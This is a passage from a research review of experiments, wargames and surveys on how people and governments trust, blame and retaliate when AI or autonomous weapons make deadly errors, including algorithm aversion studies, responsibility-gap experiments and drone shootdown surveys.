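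China's posture affected what the human teams chose, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. With 48 teams, the sample is too small to establish that the quality of an AI weapon matters little to people managing a crisis. If half the teams read each version, and about half chose an action such as a military response, the true difference would have to be around 40 percentage points for a standard test to detect it four times out of five. Detecting a 12-point difference, which was the collision's effect on support for force in the East China Sea experiment, would take roughly 270 teams for each version.

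Differences between teams add to the problem. Teams that made aggressive choices in the first half had a 0.94 probability of making them in the second, compared with 0.65 for teams that began with de-escalatory choices. In a small study, a few extra hawkish teams in one group could hide a modest effect or create a false one. These figures also overstate how warlike the teams were, because the scoring counted gathering foreign intelligence, imposing economic penalties and preserving the status quo as aggressive.

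A more basic limitation is that the game's players represent the state whose weapon misfired, while the injured state's reaction is scripted. The designers decided that China's public would treat the deaths as American aggression. A team's choices can show how officials might manage a crisis that their own AI weapon has made worse, but not how they would respond if another state's weapon had killed their people. No team played a version in which a sailor fired on the boats by mistake with no AI involved.

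A later game from Stanford University's Hoover Institution reverses the countries' roles. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a session in Washington in autumn 2025, in which Keating, congressional-style staffers and China specialists played Chinese military leaders. Their AI system had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Keating's group switched it on but required a person to give the final order to fire. The system malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American vessel and killed US troops. American politicians called for payback, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and intelligence reports suggested that the American president was close to announcing a formal alliance with Taiwan.

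This time Americans died, as in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment. But the players were again on the side that owned the weapon, and the American response was again scripted. Keating describes no version with a human error. Every group kept a person in the loop however dangerous the crisis became, which shows how reluctant these players were to give up control, but not whether the victims' government would have accepted that precaution as an excuse.

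Either game could test retaliation with only modest changes. The teams would play the government of the people killed and choose its response themselves. Half the teams would be told that the AI system mistook the boats for attackers, and the other half would be told that an officer on the same AI-equipped ship did.

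## Algorithm aversion: how people trust and blame machines that err

For more than a decade, psychologists have studied how people react when machines make mistakes in forecasting, driving and hiring. Some studies measure trust, meaning whether people expect the machine to do well next time, and others measure blame. The sailors' government would have to judge whether the patrol vessel's software will fire again and who is at fault for the six deaths.

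### Losing faith in a machine

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the tendency and reports five experiments on it, with 2,367 participants. In three of the experiments, people used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes. In most of the experiments, each participant first saw the model's results, a person's results, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus.

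The model forecast more accurately than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet people who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had just seen it beat a person, although the gap could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts differed less, at 2.70 without feedback and 2.47 with it, even though their mistakes were larger.

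Disappointment probably plays a part. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but the true figure was 6. Disappointment can't be the whole explanation, though, because they overestimated themselves too, expecting to get 17 right when the true figure was 2. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. This belief is more relevant to the patrol vessel, because a government that holds it about naval software has more reason to fear a repeat after a software error than after an officer's error.

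People tend to trust algorithms at first. Before seeing any results, participants had more confidence in the model than in themselves. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up by Dietvorst's team, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Aversion therefore seems most likely when people have seen a machine err and have no control over it, which is the position of a foreign government whose sailors the machine has just killed.

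### Judging the harm

None of those bad forecasts hurt anyone. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues studied moral judgement by giving 5,904 Americans short stories in which either a person or a machine took the same action. About 150 to 200 people judged each version.

In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of failure. When the full evacuation failed and many people died, readers judged the algorithm's decision more harmful and less moral than the politician's, though they saw both as equally intentional. But they also rated the politician more highly when the evacuation succeeded, and rated the two about equally when they chose the safe option. Some of the apparent anger at a machine's error may therefore be dislike of a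 machine gambling with lives at all.

Two other stories are closer to the patrol-vessel case. In one, a human or AI police officer sets an ambush for a drug cartel in a place full of bystanders, and the shoot-out kills or injures several of them. In the other, an officer or a computer vision system in a subway station mistakes a foreign businessman for a known terrorist and shoots him dead. In both stories, readers judged the machine's action more wrong than the person's.

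Participants judged people more harshly than machines when the harm was unfairness. For example, they judged a hiring manager who never selected qualified Hispanic candidates more harshly than an algorithm that did the same, largely because they saw more intention in the manager's behaviour.

Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge other people by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They fitted a simple model to more than 27,000 individual answers, with harm, intention and wrongness each running from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constants, it gives

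wrongness of a person's action = 0.182 × harm − 0.163 × intention + 0.513 × harm × intention

wrongness of a machine's action = 0.345 × harm − 0.168 × intention + 0.303 × harm × intention.

If an action seems wholly unintended, going from no harm to the greatest harm adds 0.345 to the wrongness of a machine's action and 0.182 to that of a person's. If the action seems fully intended, the same change adds 0.648 for the machine and 0.695 for the person. A mistaken killing is closer to the unintended case, in which severity counts almost twice as much against a machine as against a person. Under this model, the gap between the officer's case and the software's should be wider after six deaths than after a damaged hull.

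The figures are rough. Hidalgo and colleagues call one of their assumptions "heroic" because replacing a person with a machine also changes how harmful and intentional readers think the action was. The pattern also doesn't always hold. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a runaway-train experiment by Malle and colleagues in which people expected a robot, more than a person, to sacrifice one life to save several. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated it with 711 people. When the potential victim was a stranger, participants blamed the human repairman more than the robot overall, by 45 points to 37 on a 100-point scale, and the repeat didn't clearly reproduce the original difference in expectations.

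### When a person shares the controls

Some evidence from car crashes suggests that people judge machines more harshly than humans. In another of Hidalgo and colleagues' stories, a driver or a driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. Readers judged the driverless car's action more harmful, less moral and slightly more intentional than the human driver's. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) cites research by Liu and Du which found that people overreact to crashes caused by self-driving vehicles. It also mentions that members of the public vandalised other autonomous vehicles after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

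But the falling tree caused that crash, and neither driver had made an obvious mistake. People may blame bad luck when a person loses control but suspect a defect when a machine does. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) studied crashes in which a driver had clearly erred. In its three studies, 786, 382 and 586 participants considered cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each a person or a machine, shared control.

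In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the driver who swerved, whether it was a person or a machine. In the first study, that driver's average rating was about 86 for a person and 82 for a machine, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The driver who had done nothing wrong received about 20.

When both drivers erred, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the backup driver failing to step in, the machine received less blame than the person. The difference was about 17 points in the first study. The machine's share of the blame depended heavily on who else was driving.

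| Main driver | Backup driver | Average blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | None | 76 |
| Machine | Another machine | 68 (for the main driver) |
| Machine | Person | 57–60 |
| Person | Machine | 49–53 |

These ratings combine blame for the car with blame for its maker. People thought the human and machine drivers were equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the lower blame. The difference in blame disappeared in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

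Awad and colleagues see the same pattern in the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a truck, but the press focused on the driver, partly because of an unfounded rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film.

If an officer had been supervising the patrol vessel's software and failed to stop it from firing, these results suggest that people would shift much of the blame from the software to the officer. The vessel's owner would then have someone to court-martial, which weakens the argument that machine errors bring retaliation because there is no culprit. But an officer who had only seconds to react might be blamed more because it is convenient than because they deserve it.

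### What moves the blame

How autonomous a machine seems is probably one influence on how much people blame it. Lima and colleagues cite several studies in which people blamed autonomous systems more than systems that relied on human input. Their own experiment couldn't show whether perceived autonomy causes the extra blame, because they failed to change how autonomous an AI system seemed to participants.

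Three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, covered decisions by algorithms that harmed people. Blame for the AI system depended mostly on whether a participant thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who thought so blamed the system about as much as they blamed the people involved, and the others didn't blame it. Unfairness increased blame for the designers, and harmfulness did more to increase blame for the users. Neither had much effect on blame for the machine. A simple explanation from the system made no difference unless it was plainly discriminatory, in which case participants blamed the designers and users more.

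This can be consistent with the finding that people judge machines by the harm they do, because the two studies asked different questions. Hidalgo and colleagues asked how wrong an action was, whereas Lima and colleagues asked how much blame each party deserved. Someone can think that software did something terrible and still consider it pointless to blame software. The people who built or used the machine are then the obvious targets for that person's anger.

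Responsibility can also move upwards. Hidalgo and colleagues had participants read about advertisements that outraged the public and were designed by either an employee or an AI system. Participants assigned more of the responsibility to the company when AI had designed the advertisement. A manager can normally pass some of the blame to a subordinate, but it is harder to blame software. In a navy, the same shift would move responsibility from the watch officer towards the admirals and ministers who chose the system. Experiments on military strikes that kill civilians test such shifts more directly.

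More severe harm therefore makes a machine's action look worse, but doesn't necessarily make people blame the machine more, and they can blame it less if a careless person was also involved. In the patrol vessel's case, people will probably judge the software and its owner most harshly when many die and nobody was supervising, because the error is then purely the machine's. Military planners could avoid some of that judgement by keeping a person in charge of each shot, though that person would then take the blame.

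### Whether soldiers react differently

Military officers work with machines whose failures can kill them, so they may not react to machine errors as students and motorists do. The best evidence on officers is about how much they trust AI advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which could be right or wrong, and participants could change theirs. People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI seem to rely on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with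 the most.

Horowitz and Kahn also varied how thoroughly the adviser had been tested and trained. People changed their answers more often for the human analyst than for the AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. This fits poorly with the idea that people regard untested software as especially reckless, though wrong answers in this exercise did not cause deaths.

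Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. But the cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the survey group did, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively.

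The researchers label those rejections algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that the cadets may simply have been confident in their first answers. That is quite plausible, because the cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI (6.5% of the time) as for a human analyst (6.1%). A special distrust of machines would have made them change less often for the AI. The adviser's preparation mattered more. The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't.

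If officers judge a rival's weapon in the same way, evidence of careful testing might soften their reaction to a fatal malfunction. The cadets also expected less of AI than the public sample did, so an AI error should surprise them less. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people, while the public sample leaned the other way.

The comparison has weaknesses. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and it was 43% male, compared with 72% of the cadets. Kahn and colleagues also cannot show that military training caused the difference. Even if it did, people who use their own software sensibly may not be lenient towards someone else's, as the US security experts' harsher view of a rival's AI accident suggests.

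### From a customer to a government

Algorithm aversion could probably affect a dispute between states most clearly by adding to the fear that the machines will kill again. A government that distrusts another state's weapon can ask the owner to switch it off or try to destroy it, but can't just stop using it, as a customer could with a product. The added fear could therefore strengthen the case for attacking the remaining patrol vessels if their owner won't withdraw them.

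The findings on blame apply less well to disputes between states. Participants in the car studies were bystanders dividing fault among a driver, a car and a manufacturer. On the patrol vessel, the software, the officer supervising it and the admiral who approved it all belong to the same state. Shifting blame among them may decide who loses their job without making the sailors' government blame its rival any less. If the blame reaches ministers, the dispute could get worse, because the killing would look more like national policy.

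Hidalgo and colleagues also suggest that people judge governments largely by the intentions they attribute to their leaders, even though bureaucracies follow rules much as machines do. If people judge foreign governments the same way, the reaction in the sailors' country may depend less on whether an officer or a program misread the radar than on what the public already believed about the rival's leaders. Friendly states might then quietly settle a dispute over a death caused by software, while even an officer's honest mistake might be treated as an attack if the states were hostile.

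## Experiments on who is blamed when a military strike kills civilians

Military strikes, unlike car crashes, involve a chain of command and an enemy, so experiments on them are closer to the patrol vessel's case. Some of these experiments let respondents blame a general as well as the person or machine that fired. But most respondents judge as citizens of the attacking country or as outsiders, whereas the sailors' government would judge as the victim.

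### A strike that endangers a child

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys about a decision whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching might kill a child, and cancelling might allow a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent, and either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. Respondents said what the decision-maker should do and how much blame it deserved for what it did.

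Many people were unwilling to judge a machine at all. Only 51% were comfortable making moral judgements about the autonomous drone, compared with 72% for the AI. The two machines faced the same choice, so the name probably explains much of the difference. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) found a similar effect with accidents, where people blamed a machine more when the story called it an "autonomous robot". A navy that announces "our AI fired" may therefore draw more blame onto the software than one that says the gun was in automatic mode, even if both are describing the same system.

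Respondents who were willing to judge applied the same rule to the pilot, the drone and the AI. In each case, more than 80% said it should launch the strike. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a later review of such research, also concluded that people hold humans and machines to the same norms in life-and-death decisions.

Respondents blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the machines about equally for either decision. Respondents wanted the machines to launch too, so if blame depended only on whether they got the decision they wanted, they should also have blamed the machines more for cancelling.

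Malle and colleagues think the difference comes from the social structure around the pilot. People readily see a pilot as part of a military organisation that can justify its members' actions, but they see a machine this way less readily. A pilot who launches the strike can cite superiors and the mission as justification, while one who cancels it seems to have gone against both. The organisation therefore does less to excuse a machine that launches, and people blame a machine less for defying the organisation if it cancels.

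Compatriots might likewise protect an officer who fired on the sailors under standing orders, but people abroad could see those orders as evidence against the officer's government.

The surveys are an imperfect guide to how people assign blame for errors, because whoever launched the missile knew about the child and would have foreseen the death. The blame ratings also come only from people who agreed to judge. About half of those asked about the autonomous drone did not, and they may have been the most willing to blame the people behind it.

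### Sparrow's scenario

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that nobody may be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In a 2007 paper, Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Sparrow stipulated that "this bombing was not a mistake" and that the AI understood the situation and had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did the same would immediately be charged with a war crime.

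*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) sets out Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons. It rests on the control principle, which holds that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control. A driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if the driver had the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the failure. Sparrow thinks the programmer and the commander are in a similar position, because the weapon learns from experience and makes its own decisions. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The machine can't be responsible either, because only something that can be punished can be responsible, and a machine can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies must not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for each death.

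The weakest step in the argument is clearing the commander of blame. Unlike the driver with the well-maintained car, a commander who knowingly sends out a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict has taken a risk with other people's lives. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that the ordinary morality of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by such a weapon.

Another philosopher, John Danaher, argued in 2016 that people who see a harm want to hold someone responsible and punish them. If nobody deserves punishment, this desire has no proper target, which Danaher called a retribution gap. People may then blame the wrong person, or the machine's owner may encourage them to blame the machine. Kneer and Christen point out that the evidence for a deep desire to punish is mixed.

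To find out whom people do blame, they turned Sparrow's story into an experiment with 307 participants (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Two countries are at war, and General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot is an experienced human called Woods in half the versions of the story, and EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions", in the other half. Participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

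Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the machine, but still gave the machine an average rating above the middle of the scale, except in Japan, where its rating was too close to the middle to tell the two apart. They thought the general was more responsible after sending the machine than after sending the human pilot. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

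| Difference between the two versions | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot more responsible than machine pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General more responsible after sending the machine | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gap in the average rating for pilot and general together | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The differences in the last row are all small enough to be due to chance, so participants seem to have redistributed responsibility when the machine flew the plane, without reducing it much overall. If they had perceived a responsibility gap, they should have rated both the machine and the general near the bottom of the scale.

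The general received more blame when a machine carried out the strike, but still less than the human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. Kneer and Christen say that people "partially exculpate" humans who work with such machines, which is confusing because it is accurate only for the comparison with the pilot.

These results count against the argument that machine errors bring retaliation because there is no culprit, since the public held the general responsible. But the public also assigned some responsibility to the machine, which nobody can put on trial, and the experiment doesn't show whether punishing the general would satisfy people who blamed both. The victims' government might disregard the machine's share of the blame or add it to the rival state's.

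The results are harder to reconcile with Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's finding that US experts were less forgiving of a rival's AI. With this many participants, a standard test would detect a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations four times out of five, so the study could have missed a modest increase in overall blame. The kind of killing probably explains more of the mismatch than the sample size does. Sparrow's bombing is deliberate in both versions, whereas the experts judged an accident, and Hidalgo and colleagues found that people hold harm against machines more than against humans mainly when it seems unintended. The experts also came from the victims' country, while Kneer and Christen's participants probably judged as outsiders.

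The experiments are also limited because all three countries are rich democracies and each participant read only one version. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, in its published form, proposes having the same people judge both pilots, since seeing the two together can reduce bias. A foreign public would rarely see such a clean comparison, although its newspapers might recall how the rival state handled an earlier blunder by one of its own officers.

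### What happens to the operator

In many arrangements, a person and a machine share the work of a strike. Zwald and colleagues found that the more autonomous a drone was, the less Americans blamed its operator for civilian deaths. Interpersonal trust also fell as autonomy increased, but trust in the system's reliability barely changed, so doubts about the machine evidently don't explain why people blamed the operator less. They seem to have applied something like the control principle, blaming the operator less because the operator had less control.

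Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that when people blamed one party more, they blamed the other less, whether that party was a human or a machine. Participants blamed whoever broke a norm, and being a machine made no difference by itself. Together with the general's higher rating in Sparrow's scenario, this suggests that at least part of the blame the operator loses moves to the machine and to the people who chose it.

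Operators may also feel less responsible when an AI advises them. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and others might die. Sometimes they decided alone, and sometimes an aggressive or a cautious AI advised them. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI. If real crews react the same way, the officer supervising the patrol vessel's software might sincerely tell investigators that the decision was hardly theirs, and the families of the six dead sailors could take this as an evasion.

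### Choosing the weapon before anyone dies

A foreign government could also blame its rival for choosing an autonomous weapon. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports how 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one in June 2022. They read about a United Nations-approved operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria, in which a commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents.

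Only 7% of people who learned nothing about error rates preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when people read that the two drones were equally error-prone. They rose about another tenfold when people read that the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians, but a larger difference in error rates added little. Starting from 7%, these odds imply that roughly 13% chose the autonomous drone when the error rates were equal, 61% when the difference was modest, and 66% when it was larger.

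Much of the initial resistance thus depended on an assumption about accuracy. When the researchers asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risk of hitting the wrong target, the average answers were about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. They rated the drones side by side, which encourages comparison and may explain why they saw a difference in reliability when the respondents of Zwald and colleagues barely did.

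After a real accident, a public with such low expectations should readily believe that a malfunction killed its sailors, but it may still blame the navy that switched the weapon on.

Some people objected to the autonomous drone for other reasons. By the rough calculation above, about a third of respondents still chose the remote-controlled drone when it was much more likely to kill civilians. The nine studies in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* found a similar reluctance to let machines make military, medical, legal and driving decisions, even when the decisions turned out well. This was partly because people think machines can't fully think or feel. The reluctance fits the idea that security experts punish a rival for delegating lethal decisions. But the objection wasn't absolute for most of the Americans judging the Nigerian strike, who dropped it when the autonomous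 drone was modestly more accurate.

One group also read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful civilian deaths, but its members were no more willing to use the autonomous drone. In a survey of a further 1,037 Americans, 57% said legal accountability would be harder to assign for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. People who held these views were no less likely to support using the drone. Concern about responsibility therefore doesn't seem to drive people's choice of weapon, though it might matter much more to them after real deaths.

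Most of this evidence is American, so Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which they summarise in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion of these weapons similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which makes it less likely that earlier studies found support only because their targets were terrorists. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than respondents elsewhere.

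*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the widest survey of opinion. In January 2026, the researchers surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system, which is the use most like the patrol vessel's software, had the least support in every country.

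Support for military AI depended a good deal on general attitudes. People who thought AI benefits society were the most supportive across the six examples, followed by those with hawkish views on military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy was linked to lower support mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. In a crisis, the hawks who are most comfortable with their own side's AI weapons may also be the quickest to demand retaliation when a rival's weapon kills their compatriots. Jungherr and colleagues didn't ask about this. A survey that did would help show whether people who tolerate a technology also tolerate an enemy's use of it.

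### Where the blame lands

The experiments measured blame for some of the possible culprits and ignored others. For the patrol vessel, they suggest the following.

| Possible culprit | What the research found | What it might mean after the six deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Kneer and Christen's participants held it responsible, but less than a human pilot | Some of the anger has no target that anyone can punish |
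| The operator | Zwald and colleagues found less blame as autonomy rose | A court martial of the supervising officer may satisfy fewer people |
| The commander | Kneer and Christen found more responsibility for a general who sent a machine | Dismissing the admiral who deployed the software may do more to calm the public |
| The manufacturer | Evidence comes mainly from civilian crashes | The owner may try to blame a contractor |
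| The state | None of these experiments measured blame for it | Its rating would bear most directly on retaliation |

*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes research in which people blamed automation and its designers more, and thought victims deserved more compensation, after a crash caused by automation than after an equally severe crash caused by humans. If governments react similarly, they might respond to a machine's error by demanding more compensation, which is much less escalatory than military retaliation.

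Commanders and states are hard to separate because an admiral acts for a government. Some scholars would make the link explicit. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* examines the related proposal that commanders answer for harm done by AI under their command.

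An arrangement like this would give the sailors' government a named person to hold to account, and that person's resignation could let both sides de-escalate. But the higher the person's rank, the more the killing becomes an act of the state. No known experiment has tested whether naming someone in advance would calm a foreign public or give it a more important person to blame.

### The missing victims

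None of the respondents in these surveys had lost anyone in such a strike. The Americans who chose between two drones were deciding how their country's coalition should attack a village in Nigeria, and using a drone would spare the coalition's troops. Respondents on the attacking side can weigh civilian deaths against that benefit, which the people being attacked do not share.

In five studies, Danielson and colleagues (2024) found that people tend to assume that unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, which makes them less concerned about collateral damage. The victims' relatives know who the bystanders were, so a survey of the attacking country's public may understate the anger on the other side, whether a pilot or a program made the mistake.

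It is less clear whether the injured side would care more about the difference between a human pilot and a computer program. It might if being killed by a machine feels like an added insult, or if the machine symbolizes the attacker's wealth and distance. But it might also care less, because a grieving town may see the operator, the general and the contractor all as the enemy.

Surveys of the people most exposed to such weapons would help, but they are rare. Jungherr and colleagues note that none of the nine countries they surveyed is an active conflict zone, and they name Ukraine as one omission. They also left out Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, several of which are building military AI. Even the experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment, who judged from the injured side, were responding to hypothetical deaths.

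Researchers could adapt the existing designs fairly easily. They would need to make the victims in Kneer and Christen's story the participants' compatriots, change the war crime to an error, and add the enemy government to the list of those whom participants can hold responsible. They could also ask what participants want their own government to do in response. If participants blamed the enemy government more for a machine's error than for a person's, but wanted the same response to both, they would be angrier without wanting more retaliation.

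## Wargames, surveys and incidents in which the machine is what gets destroyed

Experiments on drones in crises measure retaliation more directly than the experiments on blame do. Participants usually represent a state whose aircraft a rival has shot down and choose how that state responds.

In these wargames and surveys, the drone is destroyed and kills nobody, so they don't measure how people respond to deaths caused by machines. Participants respond much less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, and people often cite this result as evidence that machines calm disputes.

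### Seven planning teams

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. The games took place at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017, according to his shorter account, *Game of Drones* (2019). Each team played the planning cell of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

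In the scenario, an American ally called Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people aboard had died.

All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes regardless of what they lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but seven teams are far too few to show how large the effect would be among real planners.

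Participants joked about the drone but didn't ignore its loss. One asked where to bury the survivors, and another suggested sending Katunia a bill. Yet three of the four teams worried about looking weak, and some participants feared that Katunia would fire on a crewed aircraft next. Their plans included condemning Katunia at the United Nations, threatening sanctions, sending fighters to escort later flights and raising the alert level of American forces. Lin-Greenberg reports in the dissertation that one team first agreed to destroy the missile site but then settled for a show of force.

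The teams that lost a crew spoke more angrily. An Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But these teams spent most of their discussion on how to prevent another attack. On one team, a cyber officer wanted to move forces into position and wait, an aviator wanted to hit a missile site at once, and an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of sites or a command post. They settled on a single missile site, which an aircraft could attack without leaving friendly airspace. Another team chose aircraft hangars because fewer people were likely to die there.

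The third team planned to attack any Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of the three teams decided to send troops into Katunia for the remains. Only one drone team considered a mission to recover or destroy the wreckage, and only if it was easy. A death can therefore escalate a dispute even when no one wants revenge, because soldiers feel obliged to bring the bodies home.

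Lin-Greenberg concludes that practical aims dominated the discussions and that anger made some participants more willing to take risks. The games may understate the anger. Nobody used words such as "vengeance", and Lin-Greenberg suggests that training in the laws of war may have discouraged such language.

If the sailors' government reasoned as these teams did, fear of another killing would influence it more than desire for revenge, whether an officer or software had fired.

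### When the pilot survives

The wargames can't separate the effect of deaths from the effect of having people aboard, because everyone on the crewed plane died. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar shootdown, varying whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a stronger response after losing a crewed aircraft than after losing a drone, even when the pilot survived.

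The dissertation gives a fuller breakdown of answers from 78 officers and 1,609 members of the American public, who read that a rival had shot down either a crewed U-2 or a Global Hawk drone on a routine flight in international airspace. The table combines the public's answers about weak and strong rivals.

| What happened | Officers choosing a show of force or airstrike | Officers choosing an airstrike | Public choosing a show of force or airstrike | Public choosing an airstrike |
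|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |
| Pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Drone destroyed | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |

Among both officers and the public, support for a military response was about 16 points higher when a pilot was aboard and rescued than when the aircraft was a drone. The pilot's death added another 28 points among officers and 11 among the public. For the public, more than half of the difference between losing a drone and losing a pilot therefore arose without anyone dying. The officers' figures are much less certain because only about 20 officers read each version, and their 16-point difference could easily be due to chance.

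Lin-Greenberg suggests that a rival that fires on a crewed aircraft has shown it is willing to kill, and that the pilot's survival may look like luck. Respondents may also have thought that the crewed plane cost more. The first explanation matters more for the patrol vessel, because it implies that people respond to the risk a rival was willing to take with their compatriots' lives as well as to the harm done. A state that sends badly tested software to sea has also taken such a risk, though without aiming at anyone.

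Respondents' written explanations suggest that many saw the loss of a drone as trivial. About 37% of members of the public who read about a drone described the shootdown as low stakes, compared with 8% when the pilot was rescued and 1% when the pilot died. One respondent wrote, "No Blood, No Foul." Some officers disagreed. An Air Force lieutenant colonel thought that the type of aircraft shouldn't affect policy and that a response was necessary even if no pilot had died.

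### Americans, Indians and the next plane

An earlier survey found an even larger difference. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports the answers of 259 Americans, 263 Indians and 656 people with an interest in security, whom the think tank recruited in 2016. Respondents imagined their country or a close ally in an important territorial dispute. A rival had shot down one of their country's aircraft over the disputed area, and their military proposed to shoot down the next military plane the rival sent there, crewed or not.

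Among the American public, 23% approved of retaliation if their country had lost a drone, and 64% approved if it had lost a crewed aircraft. The wording probably widened this gap. Respondents whose country had lost a drone could not choose to shoot down only a drone in return, so approving meant being prepared to kill a pilot over a machine. The question also didn't say what had happened to the crew of the lost aircraft, so respondents had to imagine it.

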